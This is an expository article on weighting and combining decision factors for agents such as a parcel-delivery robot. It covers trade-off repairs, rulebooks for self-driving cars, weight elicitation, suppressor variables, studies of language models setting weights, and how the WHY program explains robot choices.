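Adding the factors requires stronger assumptions when an agent averages its totals over uncertain outcomes. Keeney's utility independence condition applies the same idea to gambles, but it still allows formulas that multiply the factors. Suppose one route has equal chances of being fast and clear or slow and crowded, while another has equal chances of being fast and crowded or slow and clear. Adding the factors gives both routes the same average total, but someone who especially wants to avoid slow and crowded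 trips will prefer the second.

### A compromise that no weights can select

Suppose an agent has three options, which score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) on two factors. Many people would pick the third because it is tolerable on both. If the factors have weights w₁ and w₂, which aren't negative and aren't both zero, the totals are w₁, w₂ and 0.45 × (w₁ + w₂). The larger weight is always at least half of w₁ + w₂, so an agent that picks the highest total never picks the third option.

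On a graph with one factor along each axis, the compromise lies just below the straight line between the two extremes. It is still on the Pareto front, the set of options that nobody can improve on one factor without losing something on another. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) describes maximising a weighted sum as sliding a straight line across the graph, at an angle set by the weights, until it touches the last available option. If the front has a dent, an option inside the dent is never the last one the line touches, whatever the weights.

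How much this matters depends on the options available to the agent. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, used 11 pairs of weights to train agents on a game in which a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the steps needed to reach it. In the version they used, the whole front bends inwards. They also tested agents in a second game with three objectives. Results depended heavily on the shape of the front, and the agents often lost good solutions that they had found earlier in training. By contrast, *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes a search for better "harnesses", the software that surrounds a language model and lets it act. On one benchmark with two objectives, the front held two harnesses in the early rounds, but by the last round a single harness was best on both objectives, so any positive weights would have picked it.

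The sum's answer can also be reasonable. An agent that alternates between the two extreme options averages 0.5 on both factors, which is better than the compromise's 0.45. If only long-run averages matter, as they might for energy use, the compromise is inferior. If each occasion matters separately, as it does to a person whom the robot squeezes past, a better average does not make up for the occasions that go badly.

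### What the repairs cost

The table shows whether each repair can make the compromise win and whether it can switch the robot from the atrium to the corridor when the battery is low.

| Repair | Compromise can win | Low charge can change the route |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge options by their worst shortfall | Yes | No |
| Veto rules | Yes | Only if a rule mentions charge |
| Curved scales | Yes | No |
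| Terms for pairs of factors | Yes | Yes, if charge is in a pair |
| Weights that depend on the situation | No | Yes |
| Priority order | Yes, with thresholds | Only if the order or a threshold depends on charge |

Chebyshev (or Tchebycheff) scoring judges options by their worst shortfall instead of a sum. The agent measures how far each option falls short of the ideal on each factor, multiplies by the weights, and takes the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. With weights of 1, the compromise wins because its largest shortfall is 0.55, while both extremes have a shortfall of 1. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) found a smoothed version more robust than weighted sums on dented fronts, although it still had trouble when the front also had gaps. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes other non-linear formulas, including one that in effect multiplies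 the factors, and how they failed in practice. With Chebyshev scoring, the reader loses the table of contributions, because only the worst factor determines an option's score and a gain on any other factor doesn't change it.

Veto rules keep the sum but remove some options before the agent computes it. Rejecting any option that scores below 0.2 on either factor leaves only the compromise. Each rule is easy to read, but the totals no longer fully explain the choice, so the reader also has to see which options the rules removed. Vetoes can also make the agent treat nearly identical options very differently. With a minimum clearance of 0.3, the agent rejects a route at 0.29 however fast it is, but barely penalizes a route at 0.31 that is nearly as tight. The agent also needs a fallback for when the rules remove every option.

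That last problem led engineers at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, to avoid forbidding any option outright. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) point out in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* that sometimes every outcome is terrible and the car still has to take the least bad one. So they prefer rules that measure how badly the car breaks them. Their speed rule counts the time spent above the limit, and a rule against hitting people measures the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies.

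Curved scales are easier to interpret. If the designer takes the square root of every score, the compromise gets 0.67 on each factor and wins by 1.34 to 1. Each factor still makes its own contribution to the sum. The reader needs to see the curve, because an extra half metre is now worth more in a tight space than in an open one. However, curving the scales cannot make the value of one factor depend on the level of another.

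A designer can do that by adding a term for a pair of factors, such as a weight times progress times clearance, which makes clearance count mainly when the robot is moving. In the three-option example, adding a pair term with a weight of 1 to the separate factors, which also have weights of 1, raises the compromise to 1.10, against 1 for the extremes. Part of the total then belongs to both factors at once, so there is no single answer to how much clearance contributed. The number of pairs also grows quickly, from 3 for three factors to 120 for the 16 voting Advisors in Epstein's game-playing program Hoyle. The Choquet integral, a related but more elaborate method, gives a weight to every group of factors. Bouyssou and Pirlot warn that it makes sense only if people can compare levels across factors, for instance by saying whether a given amount of clearance is better than a given amount of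 progress.

A weight that depends on the situation handles the battery more simply. Suppose the weight on progress rises from 5 to 7 when the charge falls below 10%. Of the two routes that use equal energy, the corridor now scores higher, 7.2 to 6.9. Each decision is still an ordinary sum, but the reader has to know which weights applied and why. That is easy to check when a named condition switches between two lists of weights, but Laguna and colleagues' reward model has different weights for every prompt, so no single list covers its behaviour.

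Changing the weights between situations doesn't let the robot choose the compromise, because at any single junction it still maximises a sum. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* changes the weights during training and aims to reach compromises that fixed weights miss, but it uses the weights to train a model, not to choose the model's actions.

Strict priority orders differ most from a weighted sum. Censi and colleagues use what they call a rulebook, a ranked set of rules, each with a measure of how badly an outcome violates it. If the rules are ranked in a single line from most to least important, the car compares two paths on the top rule and moves to the next rule only when they tie. In one experiment, the car had to pass a stationary vehicle. It planned a path across the lane boundary when clearance ranked above lane keeping, but when the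 order was reversed, it stayed in its lane and passed closer than the clearance rule allowed.

The explanation for a choice can be very short, since it only has to name the highest rule on which the two paths differ. But if the rules compare raw scores, a tiny gain on a high rule outweighs any loss on lower rules. If the parcel robot put clearance first, it would wait forever, because waiting scores 1 and the atrium only 0.9. Censi and colleagues avoid this by counting a violation only when the clearance is smaller than a set distance. If the robot treats any clearance above 0.8 as good enough, the atrium and waiting tie, progress breaks the tie, and the robot crosses the atrium. The reader therefore needs to know the thresholds as well as the order of the rules.

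In another of their experiments, the car's choice between two collisions depended on how the rules were ranked. Two vehicles suddenly appeared 12 metres ahead of the car, one of them in the opposite lane, and the car could not stop in time. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake and hit at a lower speed. When the rulebook gave higher priority to avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault, the car stayed in its lane and hit at a higher speed.

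A rulebook can also use a weighted sum to combine rules of equal rank, and SemaFORR similarly runs ranked tiers of rules before its Advisors vote. nuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules, but Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in a dozen or so priority groups. A rulebook that large would take some study to understand, even if its rules were strictly ordered.

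### Whether unlike goods share a scale

Some critics think the whole approach is mistaken because unlike things, such as seconds saved and pedestrians frightened, can't be added any more than grams and metres can. They argue that converting both into points of "goodness" only hides the difficulty. If a second saved is worth 2 points and a fright avoided is worth 60, then avoiding a fright is worth 30 seconds, and anyone who can't say how many seconds it is worth shouldn't be choosing the two point values. The critics suspect that people adjust the weights until the results match what they already believed. They accept that sums work tolerably in chess, where every factor serves the aim of winning.

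One alternative is to set a minimum for each factor and accept only options that meet all of them. Minimums of 0.5 for progress, 0.5 for clearance and 0.4 for energy would leave the parcel robot with just the atrium. This rule is easy to read, but when two routes pass, it doesn't determine which to take. Setting the minimums also still requires comparing the factors. Lowering the minimum clearance to 0.3 would allow the corridor, so whoever sets that minimum is deciding how much free space to give up for speed.

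A difference in units is a weak argument against adding factors. Each weight is a conversion rate, in points per metre or points per second, so the weighted factors are all in points. The rate depends on the range that the scale covers. It still has to be justified, and analysts find rates by asking which swaps someone would accept. In one of Bouyssou and Pirlot's examples, a consultant choosing an office would accept five more minutes of commuting to have another 8% of clients nearby, and would pay $250 more a month for a telephone and fax. The consultant only had to say which swaps were acceptable, without finding something that commuting and clients have in common.

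Philosophers have a stronger argument, about cases where people can't name an acceptable swap. Suppose a hospital manager can't decide whether faster deliveries of blood samples are worth alarming more patients in the corridors. If the two policies were equally good, any small improvement to one, such as making the fast deliveries a second faster, should settle the matter. Often it doesn't, so neither policy seems better, but they don't seem equal either. A weighted sum can't represent that, because two totals are either equal or one is higher.

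Decision theorists reply that the robot has to act. When it takes the atrium instead of the corridor, it gives up 0.3 of progress and a little energy for 0.6 of clearance, so its designers have implicitly weighed clearance against progress and energy. On this view, any consistent pattern of choices implies such weights, and it is better to write them down.

This is right about the need to choose, but consistency doesn't imply a weighted sum. The ranking of nine combinations above is complete and has no cycles, yet no sum reproduces it. A consistent agent may not even make trade-offs. For example, a robot that always takes the route with more clearance, and considers progress only to break ties, is consistent, but no amount of progress will make it accept the slightest loss of clearance. A large enough weight on clearance can imitate this rule when scores come in coarse steps, much as Shannon's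 200 points for the king did in chess, but no finite weight can when scores vary continuously.

People can also question whether consistency is required. The usual defence is the "money pump" argument, in which someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little for each swap and end up with their original option and less money. Bouyssou and Pirlot report that the decision theorist Peter Fishburn thought such arguments less decisive than they seem. They are weaker still against someone who leaves some pairs unranked. That person might swap a good option for one they can't compare with it, then swap again for a slightly worse version of the original, but they can avoid this loss by refusing any option worse than one they have already given up.

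The reply is more convincing for machines that have to run. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes rulebooks in which two rules can be ranked, equal or incomparable. If clearance and lane keeping are incomparable, a path that stays in the lane but passes too close is incomparable with one that leaves the lane to keep its distance. The car can take only one of them, so nuTonomy's developers add priorities until every pair of paths has an order. These priorities make the car work, but they don't show that one path was better all along. Censi and colleagues argue that public regulation, not engineers, should settle the priorities that concern safety and liability.

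A designer can also leave the disagreement visible. Suppose the building's manager says only that progress deserves a weight between 4 and 6. The atrium wins by 6.1 to 5.7 at a weight of 4, and the corridor wins by 7.5 to 7.3 at a weight of 6. The program can check both ends, record that the choice at this junction depends on a judgement nobody has made, and follow a published default, such as taking the clearer route.

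## Setting the weights

A weight, such as one between 4 and 6 on progress, has no definite meaning until somebody states how much of the factor earns full marks. Suppose an engineer stretches the parcel robot's clearance scale so that full marks take 6 metres of free space instead of 3, and changes nothing else. The corridor's clearance drops from 0.3 to 0.15 and the atrium's from 0.9 to 0.45, so the corridor now wins by 6.15 to 5.35. Doubling the weight on clearance from 3 to 6 restores the original choice. Clearance then has the largest weight of the three factors, even though the robot chooses between these two routes as it did before.

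### Asking about the move from worst to best

A weight is the number of points an option gains when one factor goes from the bottom of its range to the top and the others stay the same, so it depends on both how much people care about the factor and how wide its range is. Parnell and Trainor (2009), in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, point out that asking how much someone prefers one factor to another without mentioning ranges is not a well-defined question. The British Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) calls ignoring the ranges a common beginner's mistake. For example, people give safety a huge weight because they consider safety important in general, even when the safest and least safe options barely differ.

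In swing weighting, a person judges how much it matters to move each factor from the worst end of its range to the best. The building's manager imagines a route with no progress, no free space and the highest energy use on the scale, then picks the factor they would most like to move to its best level. If that is progress, its swing gets 100 points, and the manager rates the other swings against it, perhaps 60 for going from no free space to 3 metres and 40 for going from the highest energy use to the lowest. Dividing each rating by the total of 200 gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which are the robot's weights of 5, 3 and 2 divided by 10. This is still normal practice. *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (2026) collected its stakeholders' weights this way in interviews.

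If the clearance scale runs to 6 metres, the swing is twice as large, so a consistent manager would rate it at 120, above progress. Most people don't adjust that far. If a manager raises the rating only to 90, clearance gets a weight of 4.5, and the robot chooses the corridor by a score of about 6.4 to 6.0.

Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, gathered measurements of this error on an index that is 0 if people ignore the range and 1 if they adjust for it fully. In one set of experiments from 1995, people scored 0.12 when asked directly about importance, 0.62 with swing weighting, and 0.63 to 0.78 when they had to trade one factor against another. In Monat's example, a buyer puts 70% of the weight on price and is choosing between three cars that cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. If the price scale runs from the most expensive of these cars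 to the cheapest, the cheapest wins because it saves $200, although the most expensive is better on fuel economy, performance and style. With weights fully adjusted for range, the most expensive car wins by 8.2 to 1.8. With the partial adjustment typical of swing weighting, the cheapest still wins, by 5.07 to 4.94.

Monat blames scales that run from the worst to the best option on offer. These suit an agent even less, because its options change at every junction, so an agent's scales need fixed ends. Suppose the parcel robot rescaled each factor so that the worst option present scored 0 and the best scored 1. With the usual weights, the atrium would beat the corridor by 5.9 to 5.4, and waiting would come last with 5.0. If the robot could no longer wait, the corridor would beat the atrium by 7 to 3.

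Monat suggests that when the ends of each scale are fixed, plain ratings of importance are enough, and that also asking about swings would correct for the range twice. That works only if the person giving the ratings imagines the same ends as the engineer. A clearance scale could reasonably top out at 3 metres or 6 metres, and the same weight gives different routes under each, so someone still has to ask about swings.

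Swing questions can also involve unrealistic options. A route with no free space at all is impassable, so the manager has never had to compare such routes. *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs* (2021), a study of how to deal with an invasive species, avoided such extreme combinations by asking an expert about changes from a reference state. The expert could answer with a range, and the answers became inequalities that defined a set of acceptable weightings instead of a single one.

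Parnell and Trainor had a more basic problem. Their students would say they understood swing weights and then go back to rating importance. Their remedy is a grid with importance along the top and the size of the factor's range down the side. People place each factor in a cell before giving it a number, and a factor that is high on both must outweigh one that is lower on either. The grid also records why each weight is large or small, which an ordinary list of weights does not. Three experienced analysts needed several hours just to define the grid for a US Army study that had to score about 100 bases with a single formula.

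### Learning weights from choices

An engineer can also record which routes experienced porters take and work backwards to the weights. For two options *a* and *b*, logistic regression assumes that

P(porter picks a over b) = σ(w₁·[f₁(a) − f₁(b)] + … + wₙ·[fₙ(a) − fₙ(b)])

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns any number into a probability. A computer searches for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so whatever the two routes have in common cancels out.

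With the robot's weights, the atrium scores 0.1 higher than the corridor, and the formula gives the atrium a probability of about 52%. Multiplying all the weights by ten raises the difference to 1 and the probability to 73%, but it would not change the robot's choice under its own rule. In the formula, the overall size of the weights measures how consistently the porters follow the sum, while the ratios between the weights describe the trade-offs between factors.

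Single choices can be hard to interpret, because a porter may put up with a crowded corridor to reach an empty one. Inverse reinforcement learning therefore works with whole trips. In a common version, the computer adds up each factor over every trip the porters made. It then guesses some weights, finds the trips that would score best under them, and compares their factor totals with the porters'. If the porters' trips had more clearance, the computer raises the weight on clearance and tries again, until the totals match. It has to plan new trips in every round, so it needs a simulation or a good map of the building.

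Neither method is guaranteed to find a single set of weights. If the porters always follow their own weights exactly, each choice gives the engineer only an inequality. Picking the atrium over the corridor shows that 0.6 times the clearance weight is at least 0.3 times the progress weight plus 0.1 times the energy weight, and many sets of weights satisfy that. Setting every weight to zero makes all trips tie for best, which is consistent with anything the porters could have done, so inverse reinforcement learning needs another rule to exclude this solution.

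More data helps only if the factors vary separately. Suppose that on every recorded trip the shorter route also saved energy, so that the progress and energy scores were always equal. Only the sum of their two weights then affects any choice, and weights of 2, 3 and 5 for progress, clearance and energy fit the record as well as the original 5, 3 and 2. But suppose the robot must then choose between a short, steep ramp, with scores of 0.8 for progress, 0.5 for clearance and 0.2 for energy, and a longer flat route with 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. With the original weights, the ramp totals 5.9 and the flat route 5.2, so the robot takes the ramp. With the other weights it takes the flat route, which totals 5.5 to the ramp's 4.1. An engineer who suspects this problem can ask the porters about imaginary routes on which progress and energy conflict.

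### Weights on factors that carry no information

Sometimes the data do determine the weights and the weights still mislead. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a minimal case with two measurements:

x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d

Here *s* is the quantity of interest and *d* is a disturbance. The best weights are +1 and −1, because x₁ − x₂ is exactly *s*. For the parcel robot, *s* could be the free space on a route, and *d* the error that a laser scanner makes on sunlit floors. The scanner reads x₁, and a calibrated light meter reads x₂. If sunlight is unrelated to crowding, the light meter's reading by itself carries no information about free space. But its weight is as large in magnitude as the scanner's, so somebody reading the weights would wrongly conclude that the robot avoids sunlit routes.

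Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model that predicts the disease may need to adjust the reading for age, and will then give age a weight. For the same reason, a weight on a protected attribute such as sex doesn't prove that a model counts the attribute for or against anyone, since the weight may be removing the attribute's effect on another factor. A suppressor's weight can also be very large. By the general formula in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), a light meter that registered only a tenth of the error would need a weight of −10.

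Such mistakes could be harmful in brain imaging, the subject of *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014). A surgeon deciding where to remove tissue needs to know where a function originates, and a large weight on a channel that records only noise would point to the wrong place.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) describes one remedy, which replaces each weight with the covariance between the factor and the model's output, a measure of how far the two rise and fall together. In the minimal case, the output is *s*, and *d* varies independently of it, so the suppressor's covariance is zero. Covariance is a better guide than the weight to what a factor reveals about free space, but a worse guide to what the robot computes. If an engineer deleted the light meter because its covariance was zero,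 the output would become *s* + *d*, and the robot would overrate every sunny route.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* treats such cases as refuting the common view that linear models are easy to interpret. They do show that a learned weight can't be read as a measure of relevance. As Haufe and colleagues point out, the same weights would mean something else if the factors were unrelated, so nobody can interpret them without knowing how the factors vary together. But a porter who has the weights and the readings can still predict the robot's choice. The designer can also remove the problem by subtracting the glare first and using the corrected clearance as a single factor in the sum.

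### The case for equal weights

The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1979 that the exact weights often hardly matter. If people choose sensible factors, put them on comparable scales and know which direction is better for each, adding the factors up can predict outcomes such as students' grades about as well as using fitted weights, and often better than experts' own judgement. Equal weights also avoid reflecting chance patterns in the sample, which can distort fitted weights, especially when the sample is small.

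The arithmetic supports Dawes when the factors are unrelated or tend to rise together. Suppose the right weights for two equally variable factors are 2 and 1. If the factors are unrelated, totals with equal weights have a correlation of 0.95 with the right totals. If the factors have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the figure rises to 0.98. But if their correlation is −0.9, it drops to 0.57. An agent's difficult choices are mostly like the negatively correlated case, because an option that is better on every factor wins under any positive weights. The remaining options are better on one factor and worse on another.

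Equal weights can lead to bad choices. With them, the parcel robot scores the corridor at 1.8 and both the atrium and waiting at 2.0, so it might never leave the junction. Equal weights also fail with suppressors. Adding the scanner and the light meter gives s + 2d, which doubles the error that the light meter was there to remove. Equal weights are still useful as a benchmark, because weights from interviews or regression are worth finding only if they predict new choices better than equal weights do.

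### Asking language models for weights

Interviewing everyone affected by a decision is slow and hard to repeat, so some researchers now set the weights by asking language models to play those people. In *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026) tested whether weights set this way are reliable enough to use in hospitals. Their agents ran on Qwen3.5, a family of openly available models.

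The first experiment was about scheduling appointments at an outpatient clinic. Three agents, all using the 4-billion-parameter model, took the perspectives of patients, the doctor and the scheduling staff. Each rated the importance of patients' waiting time, the doctor's idle time and the doctor's overtime from 1 to 9, and the researchers divided the ratings by their sum to get weights. The prompts used ten invented clinic descriptions, each in a normal version, one with longer waits and one with more overtime. One additional prompt had no description.

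The first ratings looked sensible. Longer waits raised the rating for waiting by 0.5 to 0.7 points, and more overtime raised the rating for overtime by 1.7 to 3.0 points. In all 12 combinations of agent and condition, the agent also gave more weight to its own role's concern than the other two agents did.

The agents then revised their ratings over three rounds. In one version they saw only each other's scores, and in another they also exchanged arguments. For comparison, a fixed formula moved the scores towards the group's average without using a model. The table shows how many of the 12 differences between roles remained.

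| | Role still favours its own concern | Unclear | Reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before discussion | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| After exchanging scores | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| After exchanging arguments | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| After averaging by formula | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The formula keeps the agents' scores in the same order by design, but the discussions mostly erased or reversed the differences that were the reason for having three agents. The discussions also weakened the response to longer waits, from an average of 0.59 points to 0.29 with scores alone and 0.19 with arguments. They didn't reliably bring the agents closer together, and in the overtime condition the agents' weights were about twice as far apart after discussion as before. In the last two rounds, 96% of the valid arguments cited another agent's argument, but across all three rounds, only 9% of the valid arguments in the long-wait condition mentioned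 the clinic's waiting time.

Boresta and colleagues also made the beginner's mistake of asking in their prompts how important waiting was without giving a range. They then applied the weights to total waiting divided by 120 minutes and to idle time and overtime each divided by 60. They acknowledge that using the ratings as weights in this way is an assumption, and their figures show that changing a divisor can change which schedule is selected. In one case, the average weights selected a schedule with 50 minutes of waiting, 15 of idle time and 6 of overtime. If waiting were also divided by 60, the same weights would select a schedule with 23 minutes of waiting, 25 of idle time and 16 of overtime.

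To find out whether uncertainty about the weights affects decisions, the researchers scheduled seven patients by two rules. The first used the average weights. The second used the range of weights the agents had produced, trimmed at the extremes, and selected the schedule with the least bad worst case across that range. The two rules produced different schedules in 10 of 16 comparisons. In the case just described, the second rule gave the schedule with 23 minutes of waiting. That schedule was 3.2% worse than the other by the average weights, but its worst case was 4.4% better.

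In the second experiment, the researchers inferred the weights from the agents' choices. Agents representing patients, physicians and operations staff compared 11 ways of running a minor injuries unit in an emergency department. For each option, they saw only the average waiting time and the unit's weekly opening hours. They compared every pair in both orders. The researchers used 24 of the pairs to fit a logistic regression on score differences, with an extra term for whichever option came first. They tested it on the other 31 pairs.

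The order of the options affected the 9-billion-parameter model's choices far more than the numbers did. It picked the first option in 86% to 90% of the test choices, depending on the role, whereas a model that ignored the order would do so about half the time. In five additional pairs, where one option was better on both measures, the model still took the worse option in 6 of 30 choices, always when the better one came second. The 27-billion-parameter model never made that mistake, but it also favoured the first option, picking it in 69% to 82% of the test choices.

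Knowing the waiting times and opening hours clearly improved the predictions for only two of the six combinations of model and role, both with the larger model. For two of the smaller model's three roles, the uncertainty interval for the weight on waiting covered its full possible range, from 0 to 1, so the choices had not narrowed it down. The average and cautious rules disagreed in five of the six cases. The cautious rule selected one option that no fixed weights could select, like the compromise between two extremes discussed earlier.

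These models were fairly small, and in the second experiment they ran with their thinking mode off, so stronger models may well be steadier. The study also included no comparison with real patients or staff. But its checks are easy to run on any model: swapping the order of the options, changing the role and the situation, and including some pairs in which one option is plainly better.

Other researchers have language models supply the factors and weights to make decisions more transparent. In *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes*, Jansen and Pehlke (2025) have agents representing different stakeholders propose options and criteria, weight the criteria and score the options. Ordinary arithmetic then combines the weights and scores. They describe an "explainability barrier" between the model's hidden reasoning and the visible table of weights and scores. Anyone can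 check the sum, but the weights come from the hidden reasoning, and Jansen and Pehlke accept that their method can't make that reasoning transparent.

Their test doesn't show that the weights are good either. They ran the system on 102 funding proposals that members of an online organisation had already voted on. With GPT-5, the system matched the members' decisions on 53 proposals. The members had approved 70, so approving every proposal would have matched 70 decisions. Jansen and Pehlke prefer a measure that penalises a wrongly approved proposal ten times as much as a wrongly rejected one. GPT-5 did best on this measure, with a penalty of 76, but rejecting every proposal would have given a penalty of 70.

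In *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* (Han, Benamara and Zaraté, 2026), a language model compares the criteria two at a time on a scale from 1 to 9, and a formula turns the comparisons into weights. The method also checks whether the comparisons are consistent. For example, if progress is three times as important as clearance, and clearance twice as important as energy, progress should be about six times as important as energy. On 60 legal questions, following the whole procedure raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 73.3% to 78.3%, and a version that created its own team of agents reached 81.7%. The same procedure lowered a small Llama 3 model's accuracy from 68.3% to 53.3%.

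A version that worked through the procedure in separate steps most often produced the criteria closest to those of law students, according to another language model acting as judge, for three of the four models. But it didn't give the best answers, and with GPT-4o-mini it was only 70.0% accurate. The consistency check detects comparisons that contradict each other, but not comparisons that ignore the ranges. The Government Analysis Function notes that this method doesn't support swing weighting unless it is modified.

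In both systems, a person can at least see the weights and overrule them. A separate problem arises when a language model states weights but doesn't choose by computing a weighted sum, because the stated weights may not match how it decides.

### Checking how far a weight can move

Since every method leaves some doubt about the weights, the designer needs to know which doubts matter. The usual first step, which the Government Analysis Function recommends, is to change one input at a time and see when the ranking changes. For the parcel robot, the atrium's lead over the corridor is

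0.6 × clearance weight − 0.3 × progress weight − 0.1 × energy weight

which is 0.1 at the present weights. If the weight on progress rises from 5, the lead shrinks to zero at 5.33, and above that the robot takes the corridor. The same calculation for the other weights, and for the atrium's lead over waiting, gives the range in which each weight can move by itself without changing the choice.

| Factor | Weight now | Robot takes the atrium between | Smallest change that matters |
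| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Progress | 5 | 2.17 and 5.33 | up 7% |
| Clearance | 3 | 2.83 and 20 | down 6% |
| Energy saved | 2 | 0 and 3 | up 50% |

Whether energy gets a weight of 2 or 2.5 doesn't matter here. The weights for progress and clearance are harder to set, because small differences in them can matter, and few managers could say whether progress deserves 5 or 5.4. Raising progress by 3.5% and lowering clearance by 3% also sends the robot down the corridor, though neither change would do so alone.

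The scores need the same check. In *Using simulation to incorporate dynamic criteria into multiple criteria decision-making* (2020), analysts advising the board of a port varied the scores by up to 10% in either direction, first alone and then together with the weights. Their preferred option was generally stable, but it would lose if the board gave cost and profit equal weights of 0.335 or more. The parcel robot's choice is much less stable. The corridor ties with the atrium if its clearance score rises from 0.3 to 0.333, which is ten centimetres of free space on a 3-metre scale. A scanner error of that size would matter as much as the disagreement over the weight on progress.

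It does not always matter that a small change in a weight would change the choice. In one of Boresta and colleagues' emergency department cases, the best option changed when the weight on waiting passed 0.658, and two reasonable estimates of that weight, 0.645 and 0.662, fell on either side. With the weight at 0.662, the option selected at 0.645 was only 0.2% worse than the best. The parcel robot's two routes are similarly close in points, but the people in the corridor may not see them as nearly the same.

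The table also covers only one of the many junctions the robot passes through. The designer can rerun a month of recorded decisions with the weight on progress set to 4, 5 and 6, and count how many decisions change. If almost none do, any weight in the manager's range will work. If many do, the designer can show the changed decisions to the manager, who may find it easier to judge actual routes than to choose a number.

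## Explaining one choice from the scores

A visitor who asks why the robot crossed the atrium usually has an alternative in mind, such as taking the shorter corridor or waiting for the corridor to empty, and the right answer depends on that alternative. Subtracting the alternative's contribution on each factor from the atrium's gives the answer as a set of contrasts, one per factor, which add up to the atrium's lead.

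| Atrium compared with | Progress | Clearance | Energy saved | Lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corridor | −1.5 | +1.8 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Waiting | +3.0 | −0.3 | −1.0 | +1.7 |
| Average of all three options | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.4 | +0.6 |

The atrium scored higher than the corridor because of clearance. It scored higher than waiting because of progress, although clearance counted slightly against it in that comparison. No factor favours the atrium over both alternatives, so an explanation that names one factor without naming an alternative is wrong about at least one of them.

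Contributions alone can't explain a choice. The atrium's largest contribution is 3.0, for progress, but "it chose the atrium for progress" would puzzle anyone who knows that the corridor is shorter. Contributions also depend on where the designer put the zero of each scale. Adding 0.2 to every option's clearance score would raise the atrium's clearance contribution from 2.7 to 3.3, making it the largest of the three, without changing the choice or any of the contrasts.

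The result of comparing the atrium with the average option depends on how the program lists the options. Suppose it listed "wait ten seconds" and "wait twenty seconds" separately, with the same scores. The atrium's contrasts with the average would become +1.1 for progress and +0.3 for clearance. Progress would then look like the main reason, even though the robot's situation would be the same.

If the visitor doesn't name an alternative, the runner-up is a sensible default to compare against, because the robot would have taken it if the atrium had been closed. If the visitor asks about a route with stairs, the veto rule is the whole explanation.

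### How WHY explains a robot's move

SemaFORR, the FORR program that steers robots through buildings, uses a laser scanner and what it has learned from earlier trips instead of a map. *WHY* (Korpan, Epstein and colleagues, 2017) describes a companion program of the same name that turns SemaFORR's scores into English sentences.

SemaFORR chooses one action at a time, alternating between forward moves of various lengths and turns of various angles. It first applies a few rules. If nothing stands between the robot and its target, a rule called Victory picks a move towards it. Two other rules veto actions that would bring the robot too close to an obstacle or turn it back to the direction it has just faced. If more than one action survives, 11 Advisors score those that remain from 0, for an action that directly opposes an Advisor's rationale, to 10, for one that closely fits it. The Advisors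 all have equal weight, and SemaFORR breaks ties at random.

When a rule determines the action, WHY fills in a sentence template, for example that the robot is waiting because it has no room to move forward. A decision by the Advisors is harder to put into words because up to 11 of them have scored every action. Korpan and colleagues illustrate their method with four Advisors and four actions. Each cell below gives the strength, with a standardised version in brackets.

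| Advisor and rationale | a1 | a2 | a3 | a4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy: get close to the target | 0 (−0.64) | 1 (−0.43) | 1 (−0.43) | 10 (1.49) |
| ElbowRoom: get far from obstacles | 0 (−1.48) | 8 (0.27) | 9 (0.49) | 10 (0.71) |
| Convey: use well-travelled areas | 2 (−0.34) | 0 (−0.79) | 10 (1.47) | 2 (−0.34) |
| Explorer: go somewhere unfamiliar | 3 (−0.11) | 10 (1.44) | 1 (−0.55) | 0 (−0.78) |
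| Total strength | 5 | 19 | 21 | 22 |

SemaFORR takes a4, a forward move of 1.6 metres. WHY then builds its sentence in four steps:

1. For each Advisor, subtract its average strength over all the actions from its strength for the chosen one, and divide by the standard deviation of its strengths. Korpan and colleagues call the result t-support.
2. Drop every Advisor whose t-support lies between −0.75 and 0.75.
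3. Turn the remaining numbers into phrases. A t-support above 0.75 becomes "want", and one above 1.5 becomes "really want". Negative values become "don't want" and "really don't want" in the same way.
4. Put the opposing Advisors in a clause that starts with "although" and the supporting ones in a clause that starts with "because".

Only Explorer and Greedy remain after the second step. The full explanation is that, although the robot doesn't want to go back to a place it has already visited, it "decided to move forward a lot" because it wants to get close to the target. The first clause comes from Explorer, the second describes the action, and the last comes from Greedy. Korpan and colleagues set the cut-offs after looking through thousands of decisions, and they describe the match between numbers and phrases as ad hoc.

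### How sure the robot sounds

WHY also answers the question "How sure are you that this is the right decision?" It combines two measures. One is meant to show how far the Advisors agree:

G = 2 × p × (1 − p)

where *p* is the chosen action's total divided by the highest total it could have had. The other is the number of standard deviations by which that total exceeds the average total. Confidence is (0.5 − G) multiplied by the second measure. For a4, *p* is 22/40, so G is about 0.5. The second measure is 0.66, so confidence is close to zero, and the answer begins "I'm not sure about my decision because my reasons conflict."

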